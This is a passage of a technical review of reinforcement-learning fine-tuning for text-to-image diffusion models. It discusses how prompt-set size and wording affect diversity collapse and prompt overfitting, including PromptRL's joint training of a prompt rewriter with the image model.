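If two runs make the same number of images, the one with more prompts trains less on each prompt. It may also end with a lower reward, as TailorPO did on the aesthetic score when it trained on 4,000 prompts instead of 45 animals. A model that has learned less from the reward will usually have lost less variety, whatever its prompts were, so matching the number of images doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt set.

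The equation for competing modes shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a run on 45 prompts makes one of two equally common modes 20 times as common as the other. A run of the same length on 450 prompts would have a tenth of the effect on each prompt, so the ratio would be only 20^0.1, or about 1.35 to 1. The favored mode would make up 95 percent of the images after training on 45 prompts and 57 percent after training on 450. Training ten times as long on the 450 prompts would produce the same collapse, but a researcher who compared runs of equal length might conclude that more prompts prevent it. Since prompts also influence one another, the real difference would probably be smaller.

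Hu and colleagues observed that diversity always fell as the match between image and prompt improved, and they call this a trade-off. Diversity depends on the algorithm too. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* also tested LOOP, which generates k images for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Raising k increased both reward and diversity. A prompt set should therefore be credited with preserving diversity only if models trained on it produce more varied images than models trained on other sets with the same algorithm and at the same reward.

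### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would vary the length and variety of the prompt list separately. For example, a team could make two versions each of lists with 45, 400 and 4,000 prompts. One version would contain only animals, with actions and settings added to reach the longer lengths, and the other would draw equally on ten categories like those in Lens. The two versions should behave alike at each length if only length matters. If only variety matters, 45 mixed prompts should prevent collapse on unseen prompts better than 4,000 animal prompts.

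All six lists should use the same starting model, reward, guidance weight and algorithm. An algorithm with a group baseline would suit lists of any length. It would also be worth running the experiment with both a reward that depends on the prompt and one that doesn't, since the theory predicts a different kind of collapse for each.

The team should save the model often during training and plot diversity against reward for each list. Reward is better measured as the gain on a common set of unseen prompts than as the score on each list's training prompts, because some prompts score higher than others from the start. This measure still favors lists that resemble the test prompts. A second plot could use the KL divergence from the original model on the same unseen prompts, but KL doesn't determine how much variety is left. Keeping only one of eight equally common kinds of image gives a KL of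 log 8, or about 2.1, while redrawing everything in an unusual style can give a much higher KL and leave the poses as varied as before.

Unseen prompts also need to be chosen carefully, because a list of 4,000 mixed prompts may already include kettles and ovens, making "toaster" less new to a model trained on that list than to one trained only on animals. The test should include some categories missing from all six lists. For every test prompt, the team would need several images and the same measures of within-prompt distance, between-prompt distance and agreement with the prompt.

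With three runs per list and 50,000 images per run, the experiment would require 900,000 training images. At Black and colleagues' speed, generating them would take about 1,000 A100 hours, plus time for training and testing. That is little compute next to the 192,000 A100 hours that Microsoft reports for Lens.

If the curves of diversity against reward are the same for every prompt set, a larger set only slows collapse. If the curves differ on unseen prompts but not on training prompts, the choice of prompt set affects how much collapse carries over to unseen prompts. If they differ on both, a broader set protects diversity even on the prompts used for training.

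Existing studies each cover only part of this design. Ren and colleagues compared 45 and 4,000 prompts under the same training settings, but they reported only rewards. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues added noise to the prompts' encodings, which broadened the training inputs without adding prompts. This raised diversity when they added the noise during training, but not when they added it only at test time. Their method comes close to changing variety while keeping the number of prompts fixed, although adding noise to the encoding of "cat" may not have the same effect as adding a prompt about a castle.

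*Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training on variations of 3,000 base prompts. The reward is calculated for a whole set of videos, and a video adds less to it if it resembles the others. But the training changes how a system rewrites prompts, not the video generator, and the study doesn't compare prompt sets of different sizes.

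## Dependence on the wording of training prompts

A long prompt list can cover many subjects and still use only a few sentence patterns. The million prompts that Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues built from pairs of objects are one example. To train a model to arrange objects, Flow-GRPO also uses prompts that follow GenEval's fixed templates, such as "a cup left of an umbrella".

Tests on unseen prompts often reuse the training templates. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the public Flow-GRPO model on 398 new prompts, of which 258 asked for harder combinations of familiar objects and 140 named everyday objects that the reward's detector does not know. On prompts that specified a position, people judged a single image from the tuned model correct 92 percent of the time. When they looked through eight images from the untuned model, they found a correct one for 52 percent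 of the prompts. The gains therefore carried over to new content, but all 398 prompts used GenEval's phrasing.

### Rewording the test prompts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, instead had Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. "A cup left of an umbrella" might become "an umbrella on a table, with a cup standing to its left" (an invented example). They tested an untuned model and models trained with Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, the latter of which is a reinforcement learning method that trains on newly noised images instead of the denoising steps. Each cell shows the score with the original wording, then with the new wording.

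| Measure | Untuned SD3 | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.77 |
| Text accuracy | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.86 |
| PickScore | 22.30 / 22.34 | 23.33 / 23.13 | 23.63 / 23.21 |
| HPS | 26.95 / 27.67 | – | 31.78 / 30.66 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.98 / 3.14 | – | 3.39 / 3.27 |

Rewording the prompts helped the untuned model on every measure but hurt both tuned models. Wang and colleagues call this prompt overfitting and argue that the tuned models rely on surface patterns in the training prompts instead of on what the prompts describe.

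The tuned models kept part of their advantage when prompts were reworded. Flow-GRPO's lead over the untuned model on GenEval fell from 0.34 to 0.18, about half its original size. On text accuracy, it kept 80 percent of its lead, perhaps because rewording a prompt leaves the quoted text unchanged. These shares are approximate because the public Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT models started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while the paper labels its untuned model only as SD3.

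The rewriter could have caused some of the drop. If it spoiled 12 percent of the prompts, for example by losing an object, Flow-GRPO would fall from 0.92 to 0.81 without any overfitting. The untuned model would lose only 0.07, and clearer wording in the other prompts could more than make up for that, since the model fails on 42 percent of the images for the original prompts. Rewriting can also hurt a model that has had no such reward training. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite instructions for the image editor FLUX.1-Kontext, the editor's average score fell from 1.19 to 1.01. Checking that each rewrite still asks for the same objects, colors and positions would help to show how much of the drop is overfitting.

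### Too little variety to learn from

The other failure Wang and colleagues describe is exploration collapse. Reinforcement learning needs varied images to learn what the reward favors, but newer generators produce very similar images for the same prompt. On a few example prompts, the CLIP similarity between images (1 means identical) was 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev. Giving FLUX.1-dev a different rewrite of the prompt for each image lowered the similarity to 0.84 or 0.85.

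All of these images come from models without the team's reward training. They show that a newer model can start with little variety, but not that reward fine-tuning reduced it. Some of the variety gained from rewriting prompts is also expected, because adding a sunset or a wooden table to a prompt changes what the picture should show.

Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 held-out prompts, before and after Flow-GRPO training, and compared the images for each prompt using DINOv2, an image-recognition network. The average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. This is direct evidence that a loss of variety within prompts can carry over to unseen ones, which the studies of diversity-preserving methods did not measure. The loss was largest for spatial relations, where the distance fell from 0.39 to 0.22 and the correct images tended to share one layout.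 Some of the loss comes from the higher success rate, since failed images differ from one another in many ways. Zhang and Liu used GenEval's templates, so their result doesn't show whether rewording the prompts would restore the variety.

Low variety matters most when successes are rare. If an image succeeds with probability p and the reward gives no partial credit, a group of G images contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.05 and eight images, 66 percent of groups provide no training signal for the task. If six of the eight images used rewrites that raised p to 0.20, the figure would fall to 24 percent. Rewriting could therefore speed up training even if the finished model's images were no more varied.

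### Training the rewriter and the image model together

PromptRL rewrites prompts during training. For each training prompt c₀, it keeps two copies of the original and uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to generate six rewrites. FLUX.1-dev makes one image from each of the eight prompts, with different random noise each time. GRPO then calculates each image's advantage Aᵢ within this group of eight, so images from the original prompt are compared directly with images from the rewrites.

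Both models then learn from the same advantages. If cᵢ is the wording used for image xᵢ, the updates follow

Image model: Σ Aᵢ ∇ log pθ(xᵢ | cᵢ), for i = 1 to 8

Rewriter: Σ Aᵢ ∇ log πφ(cᵢ | c₀), for i = 3 to 8

where θ and φ are the weights of the image model and the rewriter. The image model learns from all eight images. The rewriter learns only from the six prompts it wrote, and makes a wording more probable if its image scored above the group's average. It also gets a reward for producing its answer in the required format. No gradient passes from one model to the other, and each has its own KL penalty.

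Keeping some original prompts was essential. Wang and colleagues varied how many of the eight prompts were originals, then tested the image model on GenEval without the rewriter.

| Originals kept | Position | Counting | GenEval average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

A model trained only on rewrites did much worse on the original wording, mainly because it placed objects incorrectly. Position accounts for about two thirds of the difference between keeping no originals and keeping two. This is better evidence of prompt overfitting than the first test, because the test prompts are the same in every row, so a faulty rewrite at test time cannot explain the result. It also shows that training on varied wording does not automatically prepare a model for plain wording.

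The result for one original is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewriter soon finds better wordings, so the single original keeps getting a negative advantage and the model learns little from it. But suppose originals earn an average reward of a and rewrites earn b. If m of the n prompts are originals, an original falls short of the group average by

(1 − m/n) · (b − a)

With eight prompts, this is 0.875 of the difference when m is 1 and 0.75 when m is 2. That change is small for a rise in GenEval from 0.77 to 0.94. The team points out that two originals can also be compared with each other, but the table gives only one score per setting, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed to the rise.

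### Comparison with image-only training

Wang and colleagues trained an image model without a rewriter on twice as many images to test whether more training would achieve the same gains. PromptRL used about 200,000 images for GenEval, so the comparison run would have used about 400,000.

| Measure | Image-only, twice the images | PromptRL without its rewriter | PromptRL with its rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
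| GenEval | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| PickScore | 23.85 | 24.01 | 24.05 |

PromptRL scored higher on all three measures, but most of its lead on GenEval comes from using the rewriter at test time. Without the rewriter, the two image models differ by only 0.01. Joint training seems to have improved the image model itself more clearly on text than on GenEval, and it reached a similar GenEval score with half the images.

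Wang and colleagues conclude that additional images alone cannot overcome exploration collapse or prompt overfitting. The comparison does not test this, because it includes only scores, with no measure of how similar the images for one prompt are and no test with reworded prompts. The image-only model may therefore have been better or worse than PromptRL in either respect.

PromptRL's image model still depends on wording. When the team replaced its rewriter with Qwen-3, another language model, its GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, below the 0.94 it scored with no rewriter. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the image model and the original rewriter having adapted to each other, and suggest training with several rewriters. The drop from 0.94 to 0.88 is smaller than Flow-GRPO's drop from 0.92 to 0.81, but the tests used different rewriters and image models.

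Some of the gain comes from the wording of the prompts. PromptRL's rewriter raised SD3's GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.77, although it had never trained with that model. A rewriter trained for SD3 raised the score to 0.83 without changing the image model's weights. The untuned model could evidently draw many of these scenes but needed different wording.

### Why a style can spread further than a skill

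The rewording results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a style learned on animals can spread to toasters. Both are possible if only part of what the network learns depends on the prompt:

Δ(x, c) = u(x) + v(x, e(c))

Here, Δ is the change to the network's prediction for an unfinished image x, and e(c) is the encoding of the prompt. The shared part u could add a painterly look or a pale background, while v could move the cup to the left of the umbrella.

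A new prompt gets the full effect of u regardless of its wording, but it benefits from v only if its encoding resembles those from training or the network has learned what different phrasings have in common. When every training prompt follows the same template, the network can learn v from cues such as word order, without learning that "with a cup standing to its left" calls for the same layout as the template's wording.

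Both kinds of change appear in the Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty. It gave every image a pale background, but its success rate rose on some prompts and fell on others. Zhang and Liu found that success rose from 0 to 100 percent on "a purple bear" and fell from 28 to 3 percent on "a white sandwich". With the penalty, success on the sandwich prompt reached 84 percent.

The rewards that measure general appeal fit this explanation less well. Improvements that do not depend on the prompt should persist when prompts are reworded, but DiffusionNFT kept only 65 percent of its lead on PickScore and 31 percent on UnifiedReward. Both scores also depend on how well the image matches the prompt, and rewriting the prompts raised the untuned model's scores, so these figures do not isolate the effect of style.

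Separate experiments support three parts of the account: styles can carry over to unrelated subjects, alignment gains can carry over to new objects in familiar templates, and those gains shrink when the wording changes. But no experiment has tracked both style and alignment in the same model while changing only the wording, and no one has shown that more alignment is lost as the distance between the encodings of the original and reworded prompts grows. A direct test would give a tuned model several short paraphrases of each prompt, with no added detail, and measure both its success rate and its backgrounds. If the account is right, the success rate would fall while the pale backgrounds remained.

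The style may also come from random drift during training. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) attributes Flow-GRPO's style drift to noisy updates, which randomly alter the model until it reaches a given reward. Random changes to shared weights could also affect every prompt, even if the reward did not favor the resulting style. Repeating the training with new random seeds would help separate the explanations, since a style the reward favors should return each time, while random drift should produce different styles.

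### Other ways to vary the prompts

The noise that Liu and colleagues added to prompt encodings in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* is an alternative to rewriting. At each denoising step, they replaced the encoding e with

ẽₜ = √w(t) · e + η · √(1 − w(t)) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and η sets its strength. The weight w(t) is lowest at the start of denoising, so the noise mostly affects the layout. At equal reward, this raised diversity by 3 to 15 percent, depending on the measure. The team did not report a test with paraphrases. Random noise may not move an encoding in the same direction as a rewrite, so this method could preserve variety without making the model less dependent on wording.

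Other systems train language and image components together. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) used 50,000 randomly generated GenEval prompts, which its language model enriched before image generation. *UniGRPO* (2026) trains written reasoning and image generation with a shared final reward, as *Latent Action Control for Reasoning-Guided Unified Image Generation* (2026) describes. The earlier method Parrot (2024) combined a prompt expansion network with reinforcement learning on several rewards, according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026).

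Another option is to train only the rewriter, as *PromptEnhancer* (2025) and *APE* (2026) do. The image model's weights stay fixed, so training cannot make it collapse or tie it to particular phrasing. The images can still become alike if the rewriter adds the same words, such as "golden hour light", to every prompt. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) tries to prevent this by spreading probability across different rewrites that earn high rewards.

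*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) measured the reward and diversity of images from such a rewriter. On one of the paper's two prompt sets, the average reward was 0.88 and the diversity, measured as the distance between features from an image classifier, was 0.21. A rewriter trained only on examples reached a reward of 0.54 and a diversity of 0.20. Promptist, an earlier rewriter that also used reinforcement learning, reached 0.65 and 0.19. In this test, a higher reward did not require less varied images.
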